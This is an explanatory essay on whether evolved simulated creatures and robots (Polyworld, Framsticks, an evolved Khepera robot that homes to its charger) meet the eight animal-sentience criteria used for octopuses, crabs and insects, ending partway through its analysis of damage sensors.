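# Do evolved digital creatures meet the criteria for sentience used for crabs, octopuses and insects?

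## What counts as evidence that a crab, an octopus or an insect can feel?

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure or hunger. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so animal welfare scientists infer them from nervous systems and behaviour. They have gradually extended this inference from mammals and birds to octopuses, crabs and insects. Researchers in a separate field, artificial life, breed simulated creatures and robots. A program copies the neural-network controllers of the more successful creatures with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Some of the resulting creatures flee from attackers or rest after damage. If guarding a wound is evidence of feeling in a crab, it is reasonable to ask whether similar behaviour is also evidence of feeling in a software creature. To answer that, we need to be clear about how the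 evidence works in animals.

The UK's Animal Welfare Act covered only vertebrates when, in 2020, the government asked a team at the London School of Economics whether the law should also cover two groups of invertebrates, as a team member recounts in LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023). The groups were cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). The team's report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), draws on more than 300 studies and sets out eight criteria for judging the evidence.

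### Feeling pain and detecting harm

It is hard to tell whether an animal can feel, largely because an animal can detect harm without feeling anything. Nociception is the detection of stimuli that damage the body or threaten to, such as extreme heat, acid or a cut. Specialised receptors called nociceptors detect these stimuli. They have high thresholds, so a hard pinch activates them but a gentle touch does not.

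In humans nociception often leads to pain, but it can easily occur without pain. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex and feels the pain only after the hand starts moving, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. A severed octopus arm also pulls back from a pinch, although it is no longer connected to the brain. Withdrawal from harm is therefore very weak evidence of feeling, even though most people would look for it first.

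Pain in humans has a sensory side (the person perceives an injury) and an affective side (it feels bad). Painkillers are meant to relieve the affective side, which is also the side that matters in animal welfare law. Birch and colleagues define sentience to include not only pain but also feelings such as warmth, comfort, boredom and joy, and they do not require an animal to be able to reflect on its feelings. Their criteria still concentrate on pain, because most existing experiments were about pain.

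Scientists can use anatomy as evidence of feeling in other mammals, because all mammals have a neocortex, the six-layered brain structure most closely tied to experience in humans. Birds have a structure that is arranged differently but has similar connections. Comparing anatomy starts to fail with fish and helps little with crabs and octopuses, whose ancestors split from ours over 500 million years ago. But a differently organised brain does not rule out feeling, just as the different structure of an octopus's eye does not prevent it from seeing. The reviewers therefore had to rely partly on behaviour, and on an argument about which behaviour would be hard to produce without feeling.

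### The eight criteria

In 1991, a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published an influential list of seven criteria, with vertebrates in mind. Birch and colleagues thought the list too narrow because it singled out opioids, when an invertebrate might regulate its responses to harm with quite different chemicals. They also thought it too lax because it accepted any response "functionally similar to the human response", which would include the reflex of pulling a hand off a hot stove, and persistent reactions that jellyfish can manage without a central nervous system. Their replacement list is as follows.

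1. Nociceptors: the animal has receptors sensitive to noxious stimuli.
2. Integrative brain regions: it has brain regions that can combine information from different senses.
3. Integrated nociception: neural pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Response to analgesics: chemicals acting on the nervous system change how the animal responds to a noxious stimulus, in a way that fits the idea that they change an experience of pain, distress or harm. The chemicals may be the animal's own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as local anaesthetics, painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or antidepressants.
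5. Motivational trade-offs: the animal weighs the badness of a noxious or threatening stimulus against the value of a possible reward, and decides flexibly. There must be enough flexibility to suggest central processing that puts harm and reward into a common currency.
6. Flexible self-protection: the animal tends, guards, grooms or rubs a wound, or does something comparable, in a way that probably involves representing where on its body the harm is.
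7. Associative learning: the animal comes to link noxious stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways of avoiding noxious stimuli through reinforcement. Habituation (responding less to a repeated stimulus) and sensitisation (responding more) do not count.
8. Valuing analgesics: when injured, the animal learns to give itself a painkiller or anaesthetic, or learns to prefer a place where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of other needs such as food.

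The first four criteria concern whether the nervous system could support feeling, and the last four concern whether the animal's behaviour suggests that feeling has a function. The same five researchers explained their reasons most fully a year later, in the journal article *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022).

An animal with no feelings could easily have nociceptors, so their presence alone raises the probability of pain only slightly, much as having eyes slightly raises the probability of conscious vision. Criteria 2 and 3 are more useful for distinguishing pain from nociception. Consciousness researchers disagree about which brain regions matter in mammals, but they widely agree that sentience depends on regions that combine information from many sources. An animal with such regions is more likely to be sentient, and more likely still if harm signals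 reach those regions instead of stopping at a local reflex.

The strength of the evidence for criterion 4 depends heavily on where the drug acts and what else it affects. A drug that numbs the nociceptors will reduce an animal's reaction whether or not the animal feels anything, though if the same drug works in humans and crabs, that is at least weak evidence of shared machinery. A drug that acts in the integrating parts of the brain provides better evidence. The effect must also be specific to the noxious stimulus, because a drug can reduce reactions just by making the animal sluggish, which is not evidence about pain.

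The behavioural criteria start from hypotheses about what feeling is for. One old idea is that pleasure and displeasure give an animal a single scale for comparing things that are otherwise hard to compare, such as an empty stomach and a dangerous feeding ground. If that is right, an animal that makes such comparisons well, and in situations new to it, gives some evidence of having the scale. Criterion 5 therefore looks for these trade-offs. The reviewers require more than the suppression of a reflex, because sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, have reflexes that the presence of another anemone can inhibit. Crump and colleagues also concede that rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can perform simple trade-offs and simple learning, so the kind of trade-off matters.

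To count as "flexible" under criterion 6, an animal must be able to respond to the same injury in different ways depending on its circumstances, and ideally to try something else when one response does not help. It need not plan or reflect. The criterion also emphasizes location because of the same worry about reflexes. An animal that directs its grooming to the injured spot probably has some internal representation of where the injury is.

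Learning counts as evidence because a feeling could label things as good or bad. Something neutral is labelled bad after it has occurred alongside pain, and the animal can act on that label next time. However, humans seem to acquire simple associations unconsciously. Scientists tie sentience more closely to harder kinds of learning: that an action has a consequence (instrumental learning), that a rule has been reversed (reversal learning), or that one event predicts another after a gap in time (trace conditioning). The 2021 review counted all associative learning as relevant and left readers to give the harder kinds more weight.

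The reviewers found criterion 8 the most convincing on its own. A reflex would not explain why an animal seeks out an anaesthetic such as lidocaine only when it is injured. The animal is behaving as though the injury feels bad and the drug makes it feel better, which is the affective side of pain and not just the detection of damage.

The list leaves out plausible physiological markers such as stress hormones, because an animal can be in pain without them and can show them without being in pain. The reviewers also merged two signs that an earlier list of pain criteria had counted separately, "self-administration of analgesia" and "pay cost to access analgesia". The scheme works by counting signs, so counting one ability twice would inflate the total.

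The eight criteria are demanding enough that jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly pass any of them, though laboratory rats would pass them all. A few old reports of learning in anemones come close enough to deserve medium confidence.

### From eight criteria to a verdict

In the first of two grading steps, the reviewers state how confident they are that each group of animals satisfies or fails each criterion, based on the amount and quality of the evidence. "Very high" confidence means there is no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means the evidence convinces them but some doubt remains, and "medium" means they have concerns about its reliability. "Low" means there is little evidence either way, and "very low" or "no confidence" means the evidence is seriously inadequate or nonexistent.

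In the second step, they count the criteria that the animals meet with high or very high confidence, and use that count to rate the overall strength of the evidence.

| Criteria satisfied with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience | What the reviewers advise |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Welfare protection clearly merited |
| 5–6 | Strong | Regard the animals as sentient in welfare law |
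| 3–4 | Substantial | More research; legal protection may still be reasonable |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | "Unlikely" only if good studies show the other criteria to be absent |

Medium confidence adds nothing to the count, so an animal rated medium confidence on all eight criteria would land in the bottom row. That would clearly be the wrong conclusion, and Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb for reasons like this. They considered weighting the criteria numerically but decided that the weights would be arbitrary. As a result, nociceptors count for as much in the total as self-administered painkillers, although the reviewers state that the two are not equal.

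### What the reviewers found

These are the 2021 results. Each grade shows the level of confidence that the animals satisfy the criterion, which can be very high (VH), high (H), medium (M), low (L) or very low (VL). The final column gives the number of H and VH grades.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | VH | VH | H | H | M | VH | VH | H | 7 |
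| Cuttlefish | H | VH | H | L | M | M | VH | L | 4 |
| Squid and other soft-bodied cephalopods | H | VH | H | L | M | L | H | L | 4 |
| Nautiluses | H | L | L | L | L | L | M | VL | 1 |
| True crabs | H | VH | L | VH | L | VH | H | VL | 5 |
| Anomuran crabs (e.g. hermit crabs) | H | VH | L | L | M | H | L | VL | 3 |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | H | VH | L | VH | L | L | M | VL | 3 |
| Spiny lobsters | H | VH | L | L | L | L | M | VL | 2 |
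| Caridean shrimps | H | VH | L | M | L | M | L | VL | 2 |
| Penaeid shrimps | H | L | L | M | L | L | L | VL | 1 |

True crabs meet five criteria, which counts as strong evidence of sentience. Hermit crabs and their relatives meet three, as do lobsters and crayfish, which counts as substantial evidence for both groups. However, the criteria that hermit crabs and their relatives meet include flexible self-protection, while all three that lobsters and crayfish meet come from the neurobiological half of the list.

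The "strong" evidence for crabs, based on five criteria, also has gaps. The reviewers had only low confidence that any decapod has a pathway from nociceptors to the integrating brain (criterion 3), and they found nothing to support criterion 8. Nerve recordings had not conclusively shown nociceptors in any decapod, so the high grade for nociceptors rests on indirect evidence: crabs and lobsters have genes for the relevant kinds of ion channel, there is behavioural evidence, and insects and nematode worms have nociceptors, which makes it unlikely that crustaceans lack them.

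The team nonetheless recommended that UK law treat all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient, including penaeid shrimps and nautiluses. They argued that this would be consistent with how the law treats mammals. Nobody has tested most mammal species for sentience either, and the law applies findings from laboratory rats to those species. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 followed the recommendation.

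*Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026) updates the cephalopod half of the review. Octopuses and cuttlefish now each meet six of the eight criteria with high or very high confidence, squid meet five, and nautiluses meet one. Cuttlefish now match octopuses, for which the evidence has dropped from "very strong" to "strong". The labels have also changed slightly. The 2026 paper calls the evidence for squid "substantial", but meeting five criteria would have made it "strong" on the 2021 scale.

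An earlier manuscript of the paper shows some of the reasons the totals changed. In it, Schnell, Browning and colleagues narrowed criterion 7 to "sophisticated" associative learning, which excludes the simplest form of conditioning, where a single signal overlaps in time with the harm. They also redefined the confidence levels, so that high confidence now requires high-quality evidence that clearly outweighs any contrary evidence. But octopuses still met seven criteria in the manuscript, and cuttlefish and squid four each, so the totals changed again before publication. Octopuses most likely lost criterion 8. This is an inference from *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, in which Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) report that the Schnell team fault the main octopus experiment on pain relief for lacking a control group. The same team counted seven criteria and then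 six for the same animal, so these totals are approximate.

The 2022 Act leaves out insects because the government did not ask about them. Entomologists had traditionally assumed that insects cannot feel pain. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Can insects feel pain?* by applying the eight criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes satisfied six criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites. That is strong evidence on the 2021 scale, and one criterion more than true crabs, which the Act protects. Adults of the other orders satisfied three or four, except for beetles, which satisfied fewer. The comparison with crabs is fair because the insect team deliberately kept the framework without major changes, as one of them explained in a reply to readers of *Short research summary*, an online digest of the paper.

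### Missing evidence and failed tests

A low score in any of these reviews almost always means that positive evidence is lacking, not that scientists tested an animal and it failed. In 2021 Birch and colleagues did not have high confidence that any group failed any criterion, and the same holds for the 2026 assessment of cephalopods. The team repeat the point in *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, and add that the strength of the evidence depends on how much attention an animal has attracted. Researchers have studied octopuses and true crabs for decades but have barely looked at penaeid shrimps or nautiluses, so the totals partly reflect which animals interest biologists.

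This result also partly reflects which animals were chosen. The government picked cephalopods and decapods because they already looked like plausible cases, and the reviewers say that jellyfish might well have failed criteria with high confidence. The framework allows high confidence that an animal fails a criterion as well as high confidence that it satisfies one. An animal that good studies show to fail most of the criteria belongs under "unlikely", while an unstudied animal with the same score belongs under "unknown".

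### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Counting criteria doesn't settle what people should do while the science is uncertain. Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who led the 2021 review, addresses this in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025), a summary of his book. He suggests that policymakers ask whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking "Is it sentient?" He intends these categories for many hard cases, including invertebrates, people who are unresponsive after brain injury, fetuses, brain tissue grown in the laboratory, and AI.

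To be a sentience candidate, a system must meet two conditions. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the system. It must also be rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions. An investigation priority falls short of being a candidate but deserves closer study. Neither definition specifies a number of criteria, so no formula converts a score of three or five into one of Birch's categories.

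According to a summary of Birch's book in SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), he thinks that a focus on pain "does not serve insects well", and he looks instead at evidence of moods, working memory and attention. He thinks none of this evidence settles the matter, but each line of it makes sentience more likely. He makes snails and other gastropods an investigation priority, and stops short of calling spiders sentience candidates. He seems fairly confident that nematode worms only respond to stimuli.

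## How do the creatures of Polyworld, Framsticks and evolutionary robotics work?

Birch and colleagues wrote their criteria for animals, whose senses and nerve connections biologists have to work out from the outside. An evolved agent is easier to inspect because it is a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, and anyone with the source code can look up its senses, possible actions and network wiring. Polyworld and Framsticks are simulated worlds from the 1990s that contain such agents. Researchers in evolutionary robotics evolve control programs for robots, including physical ones.

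### Neural networks and artificial evolution

An artificial neuron has an activation, a number that a program recalculates at short intervals. Each connection between neurons has a weight. To update a neuron, the program multiplies the activation of each neuron that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A neuron can excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

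Suppose a neuron drives a robot's wheels forward and receives input from a light sensor with weight 2 and an obstacle sensor with weight −3. If the light sensor reads 0.9 and the obstacle sensor reads 0.5, the weighted sum is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, which the sigmoid converts to an activation of about 0.57. When the obstacle gets closer and its sensor reads 1, the sum falls to −1.2 and the activation to about 0.23, so the robot slows down. This behaviour follows from the two weights, without an explicit rule in the program for slowing down near obstacles.

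Most networks also have internal neurons between the sensors and the outputs. In a recurrent network, the connections form loops, so a neuron's activation can influence its own activation a moment later, and the network keeps a trace of what has just happened. A simple network without loops computes the same output whenever it gets the same input.

Choosing weights by hand becomes hard once there are more than a few neurons. Artificial-life researchers leave the choice to a process modelled on natural selection:

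1. The program creates a population of genotypes. Each genotype is a list of numbers or symbols that specifies a controller, and at the start it is usually random.
2. The program builds a neural network from each genotype and connects it to a body, which may be simulated or real.
3. The body moves around under the network's control. This is the agent's behaviour.
4. Some agents reproduce. Either the experimenter scores them with a fitness function and the program favours the high scorers, or the agents have to survive and reproduce in their world unaided.
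5. The offspring receive copies of their parents' genotypes with small random changes, or mutations. Often the program also mixes the genotypes of two parents, which is known as crossover. Then the cycle starts again.

A single mutation can greatly change how a creature moves. Framsticks' *First videos* page shows a test creature that could only crawl until a random mutation changed one weight in its network and enabled it to jump.

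Evolution of this kind changes a population over generations but need not change any individual. In many experiments the weights stay fixed for an agent's whole life, so an agent can respond well to danger without having learned anything. Criterion 7 requires learning within a lifetime, which only some of these systems allow.

### One time step in Polyworld

Yaeger built Polyworld, a simulated ecology, at Apple Computer and presented it in 1994 in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. Polyworld is a flat plain, sometimes with barriers across it, where food grows at random spots. Its agents are simple polygonal shapes that move, eat, mate, and attack and eat each other.

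At each time step, the program draws the world from the agent's point of view as a picture of 22 by 22 pixels. It keeps only one row of pixels, just above the middle, because the agents move on level ground and the other rows would add little. It then blends this row to fit the agent's number of visual neurons, typically between 1 and 16 each for red, green and blue. The network's two other inputs are a random number and the agent's health-energy, a store that attacks and activity deplete and food restores.

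The program then updates every other neuron in the network:

$$x_i = \sum_j a_j^{t}\, s_{ij}^{t} \qquad\qquad a_i^{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x_i}}$$

Here $a_j^{t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at time $t$, $s_{ij}^{t}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the sigmoid is. This is the same calculation as in the wheel example. The new activations depend on those of the previous step, so a signal takes one time step to cross each connection. After the update, a Hebbian rule slightly adjusts the connection strengths, which makes it possible for the agents to learn.

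Seven of the neurons are outputs, and each of them controls one behaviour.

| Output neuron | Effect of its activation |
|---|---|
| Eating | Above a threshold, the agent eats any food it overlaps, and eats more at higher activation |
| Mating | Above a threshold, the agent reproduces with an agent it overlaps, if that agent's mating neuron is also above the threshold |
| Fighting | Above a threshold, the agent attacks any agent it overlaps |
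| Moving | Sets how far the agent moves forward |
| Turning | Sets how far the agent turns |
| Focusing | Sets the width of the field of view, typically between 20 and 120 degrees |
| Lighting | Sets the brightness of a patch on the front of the body |

The fighting neuron also makes the agent's body redder, and the mating neuron makes it bluer. Other agents see in colour, so their networks get some information about what an approaching agent is about to do.

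Every behaviour uses energy in proportion to the activation of its neuron. Each neuron and connection in the network also uses energy, so a larger brain has to improve the agent's behaviour enough to make up for the extra energy it uses. Big, strong agents win fights but use more energy than small, weak ones.

Each agent in Polyworld has two energy stores, health-energy and food-value-energy. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only health-energy. The loss is the product of the attacker's fighting activation, health-energy, strength and size, multiplied by a constant. An agent whose health-energy reaches zero dies and becomes a piece of food containing its remaining food-value-energy. Yaeger separated the two stores so that a predator could kill prey that was still worth eating. Injuries have no location, because an attack lowers only a single number, which the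 victim's network receives as an input at the next step.

### Genes and survival in Polyworld

An agent's genes set its size, strength, top speed, maximum lifespan and the share of its energy that it gives to its offspring. The remaining genes set how many groups of neurons its network has, how densely the groups connect, and how quickly learning changes the connections between them. 2,146 genes can specify a network of up to 185 neurons, with four internal groups of up to 32 neurons each. The largest networks in the 1994 simulations had about 200 neurons.

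The program sets the connection strengths at random when it builds the network, rather than reading them from the genes. It then feeds the network random visual noise for a while before the agent is born, with the Hebbian rule already running. An agent inherits a wiring plan and the ability to adjust its connections, but nothing its parents learned. Yaeger's earlier version stored every connection strength as a gene, which took 40,000 genes for 200 neurons, and some of the behaviour he reports comes from those older agents.

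Selection in Polyworld usually has two phases. A random starting population tends to die out, so the program first keeps numbers up by adding new agents, some random and others offspring of the highest scorers so far. The fitness function for this phase gives points for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once a population can replace its losses through its own births, the program stops adding agents, and selection then depends only on survival and reproduction. Some populations reach this point without any added agents, and others never reach it. Agents never get points for fleeing or defending themselves, although both can help them live longer.

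The larger simulations had more than 300 agents and ran for about 500 generations in a week. Many of the self-sustaining populations survived through very simple behavior. Yaeger's "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, in a world where this was enough to survive. His "edge runners" circled the border, where they found mates and the remains of dead agents. The "dervishes" evolved in a world with deadly edges and avoided them by turning rapidly. None of these strategies needs vision. In more varied worlds, Yaeger saw agents speed up at the sight of something, slow down at food, follow each other, flee from attacks and fight back.

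Yaeger based these reports on watching the screen, so as evidence for the sentience criteria they are closer to field observations than to an experiment. He had not analysed the networks behind the most complex behaviours, and he describes his software tools as aids to intuition rather than detailed measurement. He says he saw most of the behaviours in several separate simulations, so they are unlikely to be one-off accidents. Foraging and following appeared in only one simulation, though tens or hundreds of its agents showed them.

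Yaeger later revived the program at Indiana University and released new source code in 2004. The papers he lists on his Polyworld page are more quantitative, and examine how agents distribute themselves over patches of food and whether natural selection makes networks more complex than a comparable process without selection does. None of the listed summaries mentions a test of how agents respond to harm.

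### Framsticks: bodies that can break

The bodies in Framsticks are more elaborate than those in Polyworld. In *Framsticks*, Komosinski and Ulatowski describe a program they first released in 1996, and the program's download page now offers version 5.3. A creature consists of sticks joined at their ends. The simulator calculates the gravity, friction, ground contact and elastic forces that act on the sticks. Neurons control two basic kinds of muscle, one that bends a joint and one that rotates it.

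The standard Framsticks neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a sigmoid, like the neurons described above. Three extra parameters control the steepness of the sigmoid and how the neuron's internal state changes over time. Depending on these settings, the neuron responds to its inputs instantly or slowly. Slow neurons, when linked, can produce a steady rhythm, which is useful for walking and swimming. Neurons can connect in any pattern, including loops.

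Framsticks creatures have three basic receptors, for balance, touch and smell, which Adamatzky (2000) describes in *Framsticks*, a review of the software. The balance receptor signals when its stick is not horizontal. The touch receptor gives a negative value when nothing touches it, a value near zero on contact, and a positive value as the pressure rises. The smell receptor responds to food and to other creatures without distinguishing between them. Komosinski and Ulatowski list other receptors that a creature may have, including one that measures its own energy level. A creature dies when its energy reaches zero, but without this receptor its network gets no direct information about how close it is to death. In Polyworld, every agent has an energy input from birth.

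Collisions can destroy parts of a body. Adamatzky reports that sticks may break when two creatures collide, and Framsticks' *Various videos* page describes fights in which the weaker creature breaks and can die. The *Graphics* page shows a small creature, "Antelope", ramming a big one, "Spider", and feeding on the pieces. One of the project's early clips shows a collision that breaks nothing, so destruction probably depends on how the user sets up the simulation. The developers note that they designed most of the creatures in the pictures by hand. The scenes are good evidence that a Framsticks body can be damaged in a particular place, but not that evolution has produced a creature that responds to such damage.

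None of the neuron types that Komosinski and Ulatowski describe can learn. Their ready-made types include a generator of regular waves, a source of random noise, a delay and a threshold switch. Users can write new types in the program's own scripting language, so an experimenter could add one that learns. A creature made only from the types they describe keeps the weights set by its genotype.

Users also control selection. They can reward lifespan, speed, distance travelled, body size or a weighted mixture of these, or they can set only general rules, which favours the creatures that live longest. Adamatzky took the first approach, selecting for speed and size. He started with a single stick in water, with no neurons, muscles or receptors, and occasionally picked creatures he liked. After about 11,000 generations he had a swimmer with 20 sticks, six neurons, a couple of muscles and one balance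 receptor. In a second run he did not intervene, and got a snake-like creature with eight sticks and nine neurons that swam by sending a wave down its body.

Neither animal had a sense of touch or smell. Adamatzky explains that he had bred them for speed and not for finding food, so food receptors had no value. By the same reasoning, selection would not favor harm receptors unless an experiment made detecting harm useful. Whether a Framsticks creature has harm receptors therefore depends on the particular creature and the experiment it evolved in.

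### A robot that returns to its charger

Simulated physics is always simpler than real physics, so some researchers evolve controllers directly on robots. In a well-known case, Floreano and Mondada used a Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot that is 55 millimetres across and weighs 70 grams (*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, 1996). Eight infrared sensors around its body detect objects within a few centimetres.

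They began with a simple task. The robot had to drive around a narrow corridor without hitting the walls, and the fitness function specified this closely:

$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

$V$ is the average speed of the two wheels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between their speeds, and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. A robot scores well if it moves fast, goes straight and keeps away from walls. Within about 50 generations, the best controllers were driving smooth laps without a collision.

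The second experiment tested whether a more complex behaviour would evolve if the experimenters asked for less. Floreano and Mondada removed the term for straight driving, which left only speed and distance from walls:

$$\Phi = V\,(1-i)$$

They put the robot into a dark arena of 40 by 45 centimetres with a tower of small lamps in one corner. Under the lamps they painted part of the floor black to represent a charging station. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 time steps, or about 20 seconds. Driving onto the black area refilled the battery at once, and the robot's turn ended if it ran out. They simulated the battery because the real one needs half an hour to recharge, which would have made the experiment take about six years.

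The network had twelve inputs: eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor under the body that detected whether the floor was black or grey, and the battery level. These inputs fed five internal neurons with recurrent connections, and the internal neurons drove the two wheels. The genotype listed all the connection weights, which stayed fixed during each robot's trial.

The researchers tested every controller in the population on a single physical robot, one after another. Between tests, the computer drove the wheels at random for five seconds so that the robot's position at the end of one test would not help or hinder the next controller. Controllers with higher scores had more offspring, and the program then applied crossover and added small random amounts to some of the weights. This ran for 240 generations over ten days, and the researchers intervened only to replace blown light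 bulbs.

The fitness function did not include the charger, and the robot scored no points while it was on the black area. Recharging helped indirectly by giving the robot more time to score. The program added up the points over a turn of at most 150 steps, and a robot that never recharged could score in only 50 of them. A robot that just spun around in the middle of the arena could still get a reasonable score, and Floreano and Mondada had considered that a possible outcome.

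Instead, the robot with the best controller of the last generation drove around the arena at nearly full speed, went to the charger when its battery was down to about a tenth, and left again immediately. To test whether the battery level caused this behavior, the researchers started the robot from four places at the same distance from the charger. It avoided the charging area when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was nearly empty. When they switched off the lamps, it ended up driving in circles as the battery ran down, which suggests it relied on the light to find the corner.

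They also recorded the internal neurons. One neuron's activation stayed low for most of a trip, then climbed from the time the battery reached a critical level until the robot arrived at the charger. It also varied in an orderly way with the robot's position in the arena and the direction it faced. Floreano and Mondada compare this neuron to the place cells of the rat hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a certain spot, and they argue that the robot's behaviour is more than a set of reactions to stimuli. They limit the comparison to function, since a single neuron with graded activity is very different from a population of place cells. Still, the recordings are direct evidence of an internal signal that combines a bodily need with information about the outside world, which biologists have to infer in most invertebrates.

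From a few starting positions the robot missed the charger, mostly by millimetres. A repeat with different initial weights succeeded after 150 generations, but when the researchers placed obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never evolved to reach the charger regularly. Introducing the obstacles later, once homing had evolved, took almost 1,000 hours and produced robots that found the charger from very few places. Floreano reports in a follow-up, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, that a population of homing controllers re-adapted very rapidly to other important changes in its surroundings. This adaptation happened over further generations, and the individual robots still did not learn.

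### Populations of more than 60,000

Modern hardware allows much larger populations. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) built a grid world with more than a million cells and populations that can reach 60,000 agents or more, each with its own evolved network. There is no fitness function, even at the start. An agent can make a mutated copy of itself if it collects enough resources, and it dies if it fails to look after itself.

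Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some water and energy, and an agent that runs out of a critical resource rapidly loses health points. It can slowly recover them by using energy and water. Agents also lose health points as they age, so none can live forever. An agent that reaches zero dies and leaves its resources on the ground for others.

An agent has up to four senses, depending on the experiment. It can sense its own age, health and stored resources, sense the resources in its cell, tell its direction with a compass, and see a patch of seven by seven cells around it. It can rest, turn left or right, step forward, attack, eat any of the three resources, or reproduce.

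The networks have between 10,000 and 25,000 weights and biases, compared with about 100 in the Khepera robot that returned to its charger. They are simpler in that they have no recurrent connections or other memory, and their weights do not change during an agent's life. An agent's network receives its current health but has no record of its earlier health. The agent can therefore respond to being in poor condition, but not to having just been hurt, unless something else in its present surroundings indicates the injury. Attacks also leave little opportunity for such a response, because in the standard version one attack kills every agent in the nine cells in front of the attacker.

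Bejjani and colleagues studied how the size of the world affects what evolves. Agents with a compass evolved to travel far inland for resources and return to the water, and did so more reliably in large worlds than in small ones. Agents with vision became better at foraging and attacking than agents without it, and this effect was also more consistent at larger scales. The study is good evidence that complex behaviour can evolve without anyone scoring it. It also shows that a bigger simulation does not bring agents closer to every one of the eight criteria, because the designers left out memory and learning so that they could simulate more agents.

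### Yaeger's checklist for life

Applying a biologist's checklist to software is an old idea in this field. In his 1994 paper, Yaeger judged Polyworld's agents against each item on a list of properties of living things that Farmer and Belin had proposed at an earlier artificial-life workshop. The list covers life rather than feeling, and a plant would do well on it, but Yaeger ran into difficulties that are likely to arise in any such exercise.

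| Farmer and Belin's property | Yaeger's judgement of Polyworld agents |
|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, not a particular material object | Met, since the agents are patterns in a computer |
| Self-reproduction | Arguable: agents start the process, but the software does the copying |
| Stored information that represents the organism itself | Met by the genes, though the genetic code cannot itself evolve |
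| Metabolism | Met in a much simplified form: food becomes energy, and activity uses it up |
| Functional interaction with the environment | Met |
| Parts that depend on each other | Met: half a network would not behave like a smaller whole one |
| Stability under small disturbances | Met |
| Ability to evolve | Met within limits: an agent could not evolve a sense of smell unless a programmer added it |

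Yaeger concluded that the agents come surprisingly close to meeting the whole list and may meet it fully. He also suggested that biologists might have to welcome a new genus, though he called this "knowingly contentious".

Most of Yaeger's doubts concern functions that the programmer supplied ready-made. A Polyworld agent reproduces because he wrote a routine that combines two genotypes, and critics could say this is no more self-reproduction than photocopying is. He replies that every simulation must have something built in, and that real organisms also rely on chemistry they did not invent. He also asks whether the complexity of a metabolism matters if it does the same job. Anyone who counts the health-energy input as a harm receptor faces the same question, because that input delivers information about damage without any of the machinery a crab needs to obtain it.

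Yaeger also doubted the list. An intelligent computer that could discuss Tolstoy might fail several of the items because it would not reproduce or evolve, yet people might find it hard to deny that it was alive. He noticed, too, that the builders of artificial creatures tended to succeed by their own standards. Christopher Langton wanted self-reproduction, Thomas Ray wanted reproduction and evolution, Yaeger himself wanted animal-like behaviour as well, and each got what he wanted. Yaeger thought a jury of biologists who understood computers and computer scientists who understood biology would be better placed to decide whether such creatures were alive.

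## Do they have damage sensors, and do the signals reach an integrating brain?

The first three criteria are anatomical: nociceptors, brain regions that combine information from different senses, and pathways between the two. An evolved agent has no cells, so the criteria can apply to it only if we define these parts by what they do. A nociceptor is then an input that responds to harm, an integrating region is a group of neurons where different kinds of input meet, and a pathway is a chain of connections from one to the other. These definitions make the criteria easier for software to meet, but most of the agents still fail, usually because they have nothing that detects damage.

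### Nociceptors and ordinary sensors

Nociceptors have high thresholds, so identifying one requires stimuli that range from mild to harmful. Researchers applied strong acid or alkali to crayfish antennae and recorded from the cut nerve, but found no consistent change in its activity. In a second experiment, the nerve was more active in water at 60 °C than in the control solution. The response could come from a nociceptor for heat, but Crump and colleagues call the evidence tentative because the researchers did not try milder temperatures. If the receptor also responds to moderate heat, it is an ordinary temperature sensor.

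In a simulation, we can answer this question by reading the code. If harmless events change an input in the same way as harmful ones, the input doesn't specifically detect harm, just as a temperature sensor that responds to moderate heat doesn't.

### Energy levels, touch and proximity

In Polyworld, health-energy is the only input that an attack directly changes. But health-energy also falls with all activity, and at a fixed rate even when an agent is idle. Yaeger gives the network only the current level. If one agent has just lost a fight and another has travelled a long way without food, and both are at 60 per cent of their capacity, both networks receive the value 0.6.

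The input is also strongest when the agent is well fed and unhurt, whereas a nociceptor responds to harm. It falls gradually from there, with no threshold that marks where harm begins. Its closest counterpart in an animal is a hunger signal. Although hunger is also a feeling, criterion 1 is about harm.

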